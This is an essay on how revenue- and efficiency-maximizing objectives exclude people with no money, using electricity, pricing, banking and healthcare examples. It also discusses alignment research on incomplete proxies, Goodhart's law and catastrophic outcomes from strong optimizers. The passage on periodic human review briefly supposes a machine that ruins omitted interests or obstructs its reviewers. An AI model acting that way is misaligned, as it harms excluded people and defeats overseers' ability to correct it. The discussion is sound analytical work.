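# Optimization objectives that leave out people with no purchasing power

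## What it means for an objective to leave people out

An objective function is the quantity that designers or users set a system to maximize or minimize. Pricing software may maximize revenue, while a public agency comparing projects often maximizes "efficiency", which in practice means benefits minus costs in dollars. People affect both quantities through money. Someone who can pay a lot changes the total a lot, while someone who can pay nothing either leaves it unchanged or lowers it because they are expensive to serve. The problem arises in pricing, in credit scoring and in utilities' decisions to cut off households' electricity over unpaid bills.

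*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) defines artificial intelligence as the building of systems that maximize a measurable reward. An online shop's algorithm tries out prices and settles on the most profitable one. A lender's algorithm approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above a threshold. The people affected by such systems have conflicting aims, so almost any policy a system arrives at has winners and losers. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) argues that a learning system used on people always allocates some limited resource, whether or not its designers think of it that way. If that is right, the choice of objective determines which stakeholders (anyone whose life a decision affects, customer or not) have any influence over who gets what.

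### Three households on a hot day

In a hypothetical example, an operator has ten units of electricity to hand out on a hot day, and three households want some of it. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for something.

| Household | Income | Power it wants | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | ten units | $8 a unit |
| B | $15,000 | up to four units | $2 a unit |
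| C | none | two units | nothing |

Households A, B and C receive a, b and c units, which add up to no more than ten. Total willingness to pay is 8a + 2b + 0c, and so is revenue if the operator can charge each household the most it would pay. Moving a unit from A to B lowers the total by $6, and moving one from A to C lowers it by $8, so the maximum is $80, with all ten units going to A. Giving C its two units would lower the total to $64, and serving both B and C in full would lower it to $40.

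The result is the same if the operator has to post a single price for everybody. At $8 per unit, A buys all ten units for $80, whereas a price of $2 would bring in only $20. In general, according to *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020), an ordinary per-unit price can rise to the most that anyone will pay, and everyone unwilling to pay that much gets nothing. This outcome maximizes efficiency but can also maximize inequality.

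The example makes an important simplification by assuming that A values the tenth unit as highly as the first. In a real house, the first units run the refrigerator and the last ones may cool an empty room. If A's value for extra units fell below $2, B would start to receive some power, but C would still receive none. The median income in the area is $60,000, which doesn't affect either total but will matter once a planner gives more weight to a poor household's dollar.

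### Why economists use willingness to pay

Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, sees no plausible argument that willingness to pay matters in itself. It matters as a proxy for welfare, or how well people's lives go, because welfare is hard to measure and offers of money are easy to observe. If people would pay very little for a good, it is natural to guess that they would gain little from it.

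The proxy works best where everyone has the same income and knows what they are buying. It also gives sensible answers for poor people in the common case where they would have to pay for the good themselves. Making B buy power at $8 a unit would not help B, who would rather keep the money. Sunstein argues that this holds even where income is unjustly distributed, because the remedy for poverty is to give people more resources, not to make them buy things on terms they reject. This is a good argument, and anyone who wants to reject willingness to pay altogether has to answer it.

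But it only covers cases in which the beneficiary pays. Sunstein imagines a poor, disabled worker who would pay $20 for a workplace accommodation that would enable her to work but would cost her employer $150. The cost exceeds the benefit in dollars, yet she gains far more welfare than the employer and its customers lose. In his similar example about drinking water, removing a risk costs $50 per resident. Each resident would pay $20 to remove it but is charged only $5. The regulation is inefficient, but the residents are clearly better off with it. Whether it improves welfare overall depends on how much the water companies and their employees lose by covering the remaining $45.

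These cases differ from the favorable ones in people's ability to pay. A low offer can mean that a person would get little out of the good or that the person has little money, and the offer alone is not enough to tell which. C's offer of zero for two units of power on a hot day reflects C's income. B's $2 offer could mean either. As a share of annual income, B is offering twice as much per unit as A.

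The proxy therefore gets worse as differences in income grow relative to differences in need. Weitzman showed this in a formal model in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity ...* (1977). Other things equal, prices are better than rationing at getting a scarce good to the neediest when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal. Rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. *Equitable screening* (2024), which compares allocation by payment with allocation by waiting in line, similarly shows that when people differ much more in wealth than in need, who gets what under payment depends mostly on how much each person values money. Prices seem poorly suited to allocating electricity for basic uses, because nearly every household needs some and incomes differ widely.

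Offers of zero also occur in real surveys. ESMAP, the World Bank's energy assistance program, presented a survey from Nepal in which households said how much they would add to their monthly bill to avoid the power cuts of a year earlier. The average was about 123 rupees, and 26% answered zero. Low income was one of the factors that made a zero more likely. Some of those households may not have minded the cuts, while others may have minded a great deal but had nothing to spare, and the survey recorded the same answer for both.

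### What "efficient" means on this measure

Adding up dollars became standard partly because economists gave up on adding up happiness. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that most twentieth-century economists came to think nobody could measure one person's satisfaction against another's. That left them with the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Almost every real policy hurts somebody, so economists can rarely use the principle to judge one.

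In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was Britain's Corn Laws, whose repeal harmed landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. The compensation is hypothetical. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually receive it was "a political question" on which an economist had no special authority.

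Suppose the operator starts by giving four units to A, four to B and two to C, and then considers giving all ten to A. A gains six units, worth $48 to A. B loses four units, worth $8 to B. C loses two units, for which C would have paid nothing. The change is efficient because A could pay B the $8 and still be $40 ahead, even though A does not have to pay anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* presents a dilemma for the compensation test. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone gains and the Pareto principle was enough. If they don't, the possibility of payment is little comfort to the losers. The test also favours the rich, who can easily offer more than the losers lose and never have to pay it. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare projects, commonly adds up willingness to pay in a very similar way. Nyborg,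 in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, writes that it measures total net willingness to pay, "neither more nor less", and that reading the result as a measure of welfare requires highly controversial value judgements.

The calculation above valued C's loss at what C would have paid for the power. But in a disconnection C already has the power, so compensating C properly means paying whatever C would accept to go without it. That amount does not depend on C having any income. If it is $50, A would owe B and C $58 for a gain worth $48, and the change would no longer be efficient. Yet if A had held all ten units from the start, C could not have bought any, and A would have kept them. So which allocation counts as efficient can depend on who had the electricity to begin with.

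The two prices also differ for people who have money. Sunstein asked roughly thirty-five Harvard law students what they would pay for a small cut in cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and the median answer was $50 a year. Another group of the same size, asked about an equal increase in risk, wanted $100 a year to accept it. An analyst who uses willingness to pay to value both gains and losses will tend to understate the losses, and will miss them entirely for someone like C.

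Defenders of the efficiency measure can fairly reply that nobody meant it to settle everything. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* describes practical cost-benefit analysis as primarily about efficiency, and adds that actual decisions will not rest on efficiency alone. On this view, the analyst finds the largest total and someone else considers who gets it. This works only if there is someone else to do so. An official who reads a cost-benefit report can reject its recommendation or pair the project with a payment to the people who lose from it. A program that maximizes the same total and acts on the result has no such step unless a person has deliberately built it in.

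### No term, a term in dollars, or only a cost

People can drop out of an objective in three different ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different repairs.

An objective may leave a person out by having no term for them. For example, an electricity company's revenue is a sum over the customers it bills. That sum has no term for a lodger whose name is not on the account, or for an elderly neighbor who comes over to keep cool, so their health could change completely without affecting the revenue.

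An objective may include a term for a person but scale it by their money. Total willingness to pay includes both B and C, but it counts B at $2 a unit and C at zero. *Equity in Energy Resilience* (Murphy and Kwoka, 2024) shows the same thing in the methods that utilities and regulators use to estimate the cost of power cuts. A standard approach values people's lost time at their wages, so it would value the time of someone with no wage at zero. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a worker in the bottom tenth of earners, on $15,000 a year, loses $60 in an eight-hour outage, while a worker in the top tenth, on $534,600, loses $2,138. Adding a week's spoiled groceries brings the losses to about $153 and $2,408. As a share of a week's income, however, the poorer household loses 53% and the richer one 23%. Murphy and Kwoka conclude that investment guided by the dollar figures will favor wealthier neighborhoods,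 though their numbers illustrate the method and don't record where utilities spent money.

A person may also appear in the objective only as a cost. If each unit costs the operator $1 to deliver, the operator's surplus becomes 7a + b − c, and C's coefficient is negative. In Kasy's general form of this rule, an automated system acts for everyone whose expected outcome is above some threshold, and for nobody else. If the outcome is payment and the threshold is the cost of service, people who cannot pay fall below the threshold by definition.

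Whether serving C adds zero or a negative amount to the objective matters even when there is enough power for everyone. Suppose the operator has sixteen units. With free delivery, maximizing total willingness to pay sends ten units to A and four to B, and the total is the same whether C gets the last two or nobody does. A sympathetic operator could therefore give them to C without lowering the total. With the $1 delivery cost, the maximum leaves those two units unused and C without power. Maximizing revenue from a single posted price leaves out B as well, even with free delivery. A price of $8 brings in $80 and a price of $2 only $28, so the operator charges $8 and six units go unused.

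In all of these cases, no rule names the excluded group. The operator's instructions do not mention poverty, and the outage estimates contain no clause about low earners. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that an objective can look neutral because it gives everyone a weight of one, but this is still a choice about how to distribute value, because it counts people by the size of whatever the designer decided to add up. An auditor can find the exclusion by putting a person with no money into the calculation and seeing what comes out, but not by searching the rules for a provision against poor people. The same test gives an early indication of which remedies could work, since no multiplier changes C's zero, while a guaranteed minimum could reach C directly.

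The legal scholar Richard Posner defended maximizing wealth as an ethical principle and openly accepted that it leaves some people out. *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization* (Hammond, 1982) quotes him as saying that people who cannot earn enough for a minimum decent standard of living are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them. Posner admitted that this conclusion grates, but saw no way to avoid it in any of the major ethical systems. Hammond replied that utilitarianism plainly avoids it, since it counts people's welfare however little money they have.

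Posner's exception covers more than poor adults. On his account, animals count only if they enhance wealth. Hammond asks whether young children must then rely on parents who may be callous. People not yet born also have no money, and depend on what the living would pay on their behalf. The most direct evidence concerns poor households, because they have meters and bills, and utility companies know when they cut one off.

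## What optimization does to interests that the objective omits

Household C got no power because its offer added nothing to the total. But every objective leaves out most of the world, usually without harming anyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about many things and tells a machine about only some of them.

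### The incomplete-proxy theorem

In this model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing the person cares about. The person's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Raising an attribute uses resources, and only states whose total resource use stays within a fixed limit are possible. Each attribute has a lower bound.

The person gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes the person cares about. The machine then gradually changes the world, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can get. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes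 they reward.

The first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound. The machine could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the process had not yet converged.

A small example, adapted from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the process. Households A and C share ten units of power. A household with one unit has a well-being score of zero, and each doubling of its power adds one point. True utility is the sum of the two scores, but the proxy is A's score alone. Both households start with four units, leaving two spare.

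| Units for A | Units for C | A's score (the proxy) | C's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.58 | 2.00 | 4.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.17 | 0.00 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.31 | −3.32 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.32 | −6.64 | −3.32 |

The first step gives A the spare units and hurts nobody. After that, A can gain only at C's expense, and C loses more and more for each point A gains. When A goes from 9 units to 9.99, A's score rises by 0.15 and C's falls by 6.64. The proxy rises in every row, so an operator who watched only the proxy would see only improvement.

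True utility can fall without limit here, and the second theorem gives the general conditions for this. The first condition is that, for any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second condition is that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. When both hold, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level, whatever path the machine takes.

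The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as, roughly, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, a household's sensitivity is inversely proportional to the power it already has. When A has nine units and C has one, a little extra power does nine times as much good for C as for A.

### How much the theorem proves

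Neth points out that the outcome depends heavily on the lower bound. If C cannot fall below one unit, the process stops at nine and one, with a true utility of 3.17. That is a loss for households that started with four units each, but if they had started with two each, true utility would have risen from 2 to 3.17. The theorem shows that optimizing the proxy would be disastrous if things could get bad enough, which is weaker than showing that it will make things worse than they are now. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, even though proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things get.

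He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its lower bound and every possible state in which it is at that bound is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start. In the example with a lower bound of one unit, the condition holds if the households start with four units each and fails if they start with two. This seems to me a better test than compactness for any real system, because it only requires comparing the present with the states where the omitted interest has lost everything it can lose.

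Both results concern where the process ends up, and neither shows how long it takes to get there. A company whose staff adjust its pricing software every month may never get close to that endpoint.

### Whether the attributes can be people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote about one person with many aims and left combining several people's preferences to future work. Treating each attribute as a different person's well-being is therefore an interpretation. Neth explicitly allows it, but assumes that the problem of comparing different people's well-being has already been solved. He also suggests thinking of omitted attributes as people missing from a negotiation over fixed resources. A reasonable settlement would probably not leave all of them with nothing.

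Reading the attributes as people makes the first theorem more important than the second. Sacrificing one attribute for the sake of the total can make sense when the attributes are one person's aims, but when they are different people, whoever ends up at the lower bound has a complaint even if the total goes up. Neth gives a case in which two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility, so nothing has gone wrong on the original reading. But if x and y are two people, one of them has nothing because the other gets twice as much out of each unit.

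The interpretation also depends on whether people compete for resources. Both theorems assume that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, and the proof of the first works only if taking something from C frees something that A can use. This isn't always true. If C has a solar panel with no connection to the grid, the operator gains nothing by taking its output away. If A can use only ten units and the operator has sixteen, giving C two units takes nothing from A. Serving A can even help C, as when the operator repairs a line for A and restores power to C, who lives on the same line. In cases like these, C may happen to be unharmed by being left out of the objective.

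I would not rely much on that luck where services cost money to provide. In the earlier example, once delivery cost $1 a unit, serving C would have reduced the operator's surplus, and the same will be true of anyone who cannot cover the cost of serving them.

Household B's position is different because the objective gives its offers some weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Its example is a restaurant's purchasing system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. If the weights are wrong enough, the system may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

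The theorem by Cross and colleagues concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded and a point on that frontier is bad by the true standard, some proxy of this kind will lead to it. The researchers stress that they proved only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely.

Suppose A and B share the ten units, their scores work as before, and the operator counts A's score eight times and B's twice. Maximizing the weighted total gives A eight units and B two. True utility is 4.00, compared with 4.64 for an equal split, but B still has power. Diminishing returns can protect someone with a small weight, but not someone with no weight.

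### Why a stronger optimizer does more damage

In the example, a weak system might only manage to hand out the spare units and then stop, which produces the best row in the table. Only a more capable system could find and take C's last tenth of a unit. Kasy makes the same point with an economic model of incentive pay. If a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong incentives pull effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. An algorithm ignores anything that nobody measures, and the problem gets worse as the algorithm gets better. Kasy thinks learning the objective from people's behavior does not solve this, because it can change the weights on the measured parts but cannot add the missing ones.

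Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion about far more capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a utility's electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it did before. Random changes would also do little harm, because the agent would need skill even to get a change accepted. But under their assumptions, an agent that is very good at pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes produces catastrophic results unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

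They also proved that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, much as stopping after the first step does in the table. Cross and colleagues favor a related design called a quantilizer, which picks from the best few options instead of always taking the best one.

It is harder to know where to stop optimizing. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between the intended objective and the one a system pursues is inevitable. Without a mathematical description of that gap, developers cannot tell it apart from the kind that leads to failure under strong optimization. The operator in the example would have to look at C's score to stop at the right row.

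### What the two repairs require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer one repair in which the objective refers to the full state of the world, and the machine improves the rewarded attributes while keeping every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. C would keep its four units, A would get six, and true utility would end at 4.58.

In practice, the operator would have to know how each decision affects everyone, including people it has no dealings with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The repair also preserves the starting point, so if C had no power when the operator turned the system on, keeping C's position constant means C never gets any.

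In their other repair, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. Regular reviews alone don't guarantee improvement, because the machine could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine wastes nothing and takes from omitted attributes only to increase rewarded ones. The person can then reward whichever attributes are most sensitive at the time, and small enough steps will always help. For example, when A has eight units and C has two, C's sensitivity is four times A's, so the person should switch to rewarding C's score and keep adjusting until each household has five units. With more attributes, combining the two repairs leads to the best possible state.

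This requires the reviewer to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those that were too hard to measure. As Neth observes, someone who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy. The reviews must also be frequent relative to the machine's speed, and the machine must not obstruct them. Neth considers a less demanding version, in which the person stops the machine when things seem to be getting worse. But the machine's effects may take time to appear, and an apparent decline may have another cause.

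People without money pose a particular problem for this repair. Kasy notes that a bank has repayment data only for the people it lends to. Similarly, a company that revises its objective using sales data learns nothing about how people are doing once it has stopped serving them.

### Who chooses the objective

Updating the proxy also requires somebody who wants C to do well. The model includes such a person by assumption, since true utility includes every attribute. The owners of an electricity company may not care about C, in which case a system that ignores C is doing what they want.

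*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) argues that uses of AI are typically controversial because people disagree about the objective, not because the system failed to achieve it. An earlier paper by Kasy gives the example of a social network that maximizes clicks on ads. If this damages teenagers' mental health, the algorithm may still be serving the company well. The conflict is between the company and the rest of society. The central question is then who chooses the objective, and Kasy's answer is whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs, which he calls the means of prediction.

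Kasy does not think that giving people property rights over their data would help. A health insurer might want to learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease. With good enough privacy protection, no patient loses anything by sharing their records. But once the insurer has learned the pattern, it can refuse to cover everyone it expects to get the disease, including people who shared nothing. The harm comes from the pattern, so an individual cannot prevent it by keeping their data private. He also does not expect much from corporate ethics, because a company that maximizes profit will act on ethical concerns only when doing so is profitable, for example by avoiding a lawsuit or a boycott.

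Kasy concludes that the people affected by a system should have a say over its objective, and more regularly than through a national vote every four years. His proposals include sortition, in which a randomly chosen, representative group meets regularly, learns about an issue and makes decisions, like a jury. Another is liquid democracy, in which people can vote on each issue themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust. He thinks the public could handle such decisions because the idea that a system maximizes a measurable quantity is simple, even if the technology is complicated.

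Sortition looks promising for someone like C, since a random draw does not depend on wealth, though it cannot select people who have not yet been born. Still, I doubt that democratic control would be enough to protect C, because most households pay their bills and may prefer an objective that keeps those bills low to one that pays for C's power. Kasy also asks whose welfare should count, mentioning foreigners, future generations and animals, but leaves the question open.

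### The case for leaving distribution to government

The best-known opposing view is Friedman's (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*. He argues that a corporate executive works for the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit to reduce poverty is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or employees. Friedman regards this as a tax that voters have not approved, with the executive alone deciding who pays and who benefits. He adds that executives have no special knowledge of how to fight poverty. On this view, a manager should not give C free power at A's expense, but a government could tax A and give C money to buy it.

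Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, adds that managers cannot maximize several things at once, so a company needs a single objective. He argues that social welfare is highest when every firm maximizes its total market value, as long as there are no monopolies, no externalities (effects on outsiders that the firm does not pay for) and no goods without a price. These conditions are a serious restriction for electricity, since most households cannot choose whose wires reach their home. Even when the conditions hold, the standard economic result is that markets are efficient, and an efficient market can still leave C with nothing.

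In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that a company should not pursue profit alone when its shareholders care about other people and it cannot fully separate the harm it does from its operations. They suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy. This could bring C into the objective, but only if enough shareholders care about C.

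Kasy and Friedman both expect companies to pursue profit and think that distribution is a matter for politics. But Friedman would leave the company's objective alone and have government act through taxes and laws. If government banned disconnections during heat waves, his executive would have to obey. Kasy thinks that rules aimed only at preventing the worst harms are not enough, and wants the people affected to help set the objective itself.

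Friedman's division of labor resembles the repair in which someone updates the proxy over time, with government as the reviewer. Like that repair, it works only if government notices the harm, wants to stop it and acts quickly enough. Friedman considered the complaint that politics is too slow, and replied that people who have failed to persuade a majority should not get their way through companies. I find this persuasive as an argument against executives making social policy, but it assumes that government will stop the harm. If government does not, a company that maximizes profit has no reason to keep C's power on.

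## How pricing, screening and scoring systems lose people who spend little

The electricity operator in the earlier examples knew exactly what each household would pay. A real company has to estimate that from data, and usually what each customer will cost as well. Companies and public agencies use such estimates to set prices, decide whom to accept as a customer and rank people for extra help. Any of these uses can exclude someone who spends little, even when the estimates are accurate.

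### Ten buyers and one seller

Suppose ten people each want one unit of a product. The first would pay at most $10, the second $20, and so on up to $100. Each unit costs the seller $15. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is $60. Five people pay it, for a profit of 5 × $45 = $225. Cutting the price to $50 would attract a sixth buyer, but the other five would each pay $10 less, and profit would fall to $210. At $70, profit would be $220.

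Now suppose the seller can estimate each person's limit perfectly and charge exactly that. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination, the purest form of personalized pricing. The seller serves the nine people who will pay more than $15 and makes $405.

| Pricing | Buyers served | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $60 | 5 | $225 | $100 | $325 |
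| Personalized prices | 9 | $405 | $0 | $405 |
| Competition pushes the price down to $15 | 9 | $0 | $405 | $405 |

Personalized pricing adds $80 to the total, because four more people get something they value above its cost. But the seller keeps all $80, along with the $100 that the five original buyers used to save. The new buyers pay as much as the product is worth to them, so they are no better off than without it.

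In *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, Steinberg (2019) explains why a monopolist that personalizes prices sells as much as a competitive market would. A seller with one price has to charge everyone less to win one more customer. A seller that prices each sale separately doesn't, so it keeps selling until the next offer no longer covers the cost. Breaking up the monopoly would not help a buyer who offers $10, which is below cost, or anyone with no money, because they get nothing in either market.

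Steinberg also gives an egalitarian argument for personalized prices. In his example, a gallon of milk sells for $5. Bill, who would pay up to $20, comes out $15 ahead, while Alex, who would pay at most $4, goes without. If the shop charges each of them their limit, both get milk and neither gains more than the other. Richer people also pay more, which makes it harder for them to build wealth. Steinberg accepts that some poorer people would pay more than they do now, but thinks poorer people are more likely to be paying close to their limit already.

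Personalized pricing seems unlikely to lower prices for poor customers when they are buying necessities. A poor household might give up a large part of its income for heat or medicine if it had to, and a seller who could estimate this would charge accordingly. Sellers care how easily a customer can walk away, and poor customers often can't. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) notes that lenders may be able to raise rates for borrowers with poor credit without losing them, because those borrowers have trouble getting loans elsewhere. It also describes how the office-supply chain Staples varied its online prices according to how close a customer was to competitors' shops, so rural customers paid more.

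Steinberg ultimately opposes personalized pricing because it makes shopping around and negotiating so hard that consumers can no longer gain much from taking part in the market. This objection concerns people who can buy. A ban on personalized prices would not resolve the $10 buyer's complaint, which is different.

### How far down the income scale personalized prices reach

Kallus and Zhou argue that personalized prices can help poor people when the goods are things like vaccines and mosquito nets, which a government or charity wants people to have but cannot afford to give to everyone free. Poor households may pay little for preventive care because they have little money, yet gain more from it than others do because they lack other care. Charging richer people more and poorer people less could then raise revenue while widening access and improving health.

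Their first test uses a Swedish survey about a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. The survey asked each person whether they would get vaccinated at a price picked at random from 100, 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 kronor. Kallus and Zhou fitted a model that predicts the answer from the price, income, age and other characteristics, and then calculated which prices would bring in the most revenue. At the single price that brings in the most revenue, the model predicts that 24.2% of the low-income group would take the vaccine. One price for each income group raises this to 26.7%, and fully personalized prices raise it to 27.5%. Personalized prices bring in about 1.7% more revenue than the single price.

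The seller and the low-income group both gain, but nearly three-quarters of the low-income group still go without the vaccine. The gain of 3.3 percentage points is about one extra person in thirty. These figures are predictions based on what people said they would do, not on purchases. Two income-based prices bring in 10% less revenue than a single price, which is odd because a seller who can set two prices could make them equal and do at least as well. That is a reason not to put much weight on small differences in revenue.

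The second test uses an experiment in which a microfinance lender offered past borrowers randomly chosen interest rates. Kallus and Zhou used the results to design rates that depend on income, demographics, location and loan history. Their model predicts that, compared with the best single rate, these rates would raise the lender's revenue and increase borrowing by women and by people with low incomes. Better-off borrowers would face higher rates and borrow less. Nobody has tried these rates on actual borrowers, so the improvement is again a prediction.

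Neither test covers people at the bottom of the income scale. The lowest price in the Swedish survey was 100 kronor, so it has no direct data on people who could pay only 20, or nothing. The survey's original analysis used a similar model to estimate how many people would accept a free vaccine, but a revenue-maximizing seller would never charge zero. The microcredit data cover only people the lender had already lent to. Both tests support the claim that personalized prices can bring in people who can pay somewhat less than the usual price, like the $20 to $50 buyers in the example, but neither supports a claim about people who have nothing to spend.

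Kallus and Zhou also consider adding access to the objective, as a fixed bonus for every sale on top of the money it brings in. In the ten-buyer example, such a bonus works like a cut in the cost of each unit. With personalized prices, a bonus of just over $5 is enough to bring in the $10 buyer, and a bonus of just over $15 brings in a person with no money, whom no multiplier could reach. With a single price, the bonus has much less effect. Even at $20 per sale, it lowers the best price only from $60 to $50 and brings in one more buyer. The bonus also costs the seller money, so somebody has to want it in the objective. Deliberate discounts for people with low incomes also raise the question of who pays.

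*Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023) models a shopping assistant that works for buyers and recommends a product only if the buyer values it enough at the posted price. The assistant that does most for buyers on average turns down some worthwhile purchases to punish sellers for high prices. In the paper's worked example, values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller with a cost of 0.3 charges 0.4, but the assistant recommends the product only to buyers who value it at 0.6 or more. With better data, the assistant can identify and exclude more low-value buyers, and prices may rise. Giving the seller data about buyers lowers prices for low-value buyers and raises them for others, without changing buyers' average gain. Because value is measured in money, the buyers who go without for everyone else's benefit would tend to be poor where incomes differ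 widely.

### Why a firm turns away good customers

A bank can exclude people by refusing to open an account, as well as through its prices. It will sometimes refuse customers who would have caused no trouble, and how often it does so depends on how much it earns from the customers it might lose.

Suppose a bank loses $900 whenever it accepts a fraudster, earns $300 from an honest customer with a large balance, and earns $20 from an honest customer with a small balance. Its software gives two applicants, the first with a large balance and the second with a small one, the same 95% chance of being honest. Accepting the first is worth 0.95 × $300 − 0.05 × $900 = $240 on average. Accepting the second is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $900 = −$26, so the bank rejects the second applicant. To break even, it needs to be 75% sure that a large-balance applicant is honest but almost 98% sure about a small-balance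 one.

Suppose the bank could buy a perfect check for $30. The check is worth buying for the large-balance applicant, because it raises the expected profit from $240 to $255, even after the $30 expense. For the small-balance applicant, the bank can expect to earn at most $19, so it would lose $11 by buying the check and has no reason to find out whether this applicant is honest. If an honest customer would earn the bank nothing, even certainty about their honesty would not make the account profitable. The same arithmetic applies to risk scores for utility customers.

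*Regulation of Selection Technologies* (Obidzinski and Verdier, 2026), a paper on the website of France's banking supervisor, analyzes a more detailed version of this choice. In its model, a monopoly sells a high-quality service at a single price, and other firms offer a basic service to anyone. Some customers obey the law and some don't. The monopoly can invest in an algorithm to tell them apart, but the algorithm sometimes refuses people who comply and accepts people who don't. Customers see the price and the quality of the screening before deciding whether to comply and whether to buy.

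The monopoly chooses the quality of its screening to maximize profit. If data cost nothing and the firm pays no penalty for refusals, it settles where a slight change in quality would raise its profit from one group, compliant customers or lawbreakers, by as much as it lowered its profit from the other. The harm to a person it wrongly refuses counts only as a lost sale. In the model, lawbreakers have extra income and will pay more for the service, so the firm may prefer not to screen at all and to set a price so high that only they buy. It may instead exclude every lawbreaker, even when society would be better off if it served both groups. Bankers call this de-risking, and Obidzinski and Verdier mention nonprofit organizations that struggle to open or keep bank accounts because of it.

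Regulators often fine firms for accepting non-compliant customers, but more rarely for refusing compliant ones. In Obidzinski and Verdier's model, raising the fine for accepting non-compliant customers can hurt compliant ones, because the firm may raise its price to cover the fine or screen in a way that leaves them worse off. In one simulation, a large enough fine pushes the price so high that compliant customers stop buying. Obidzinski and Verdier conclude that a regulator may need a second instrument when it wants both groups to have access. In their numerical comparison, adding a price cap increased the number of compliant customers served and how much those customers gained.

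The paper's theory concerns compliance with the law, not income, and it doesn't estimate how many poor people banks turn away. But its account of how a firm chooses which mistakes to make is relevant here. Honesty protects a customer from refusal only to the extent that it makes them profitable. There is also a gap, according to the paper, in the usual way of evaluating screening algorithms, which counts mistakes while taking the price as given. This would miss everyone who never applied because the service cost too much.

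### When low spending looks like low need

A public agency or hospital that wants to help the neediest people can rarely observe need, so it may use past spending as a proxy. If two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a doctor every month and the other can't get time off work, the first will generate larger bills. A system that predicts bills will therefore rank the first person as needier. If the ranking determines who gets extra care, the gap in spending could grow.

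The best-known evidence comes from American health care. Many hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm used to select patients for such a program at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

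The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same score.

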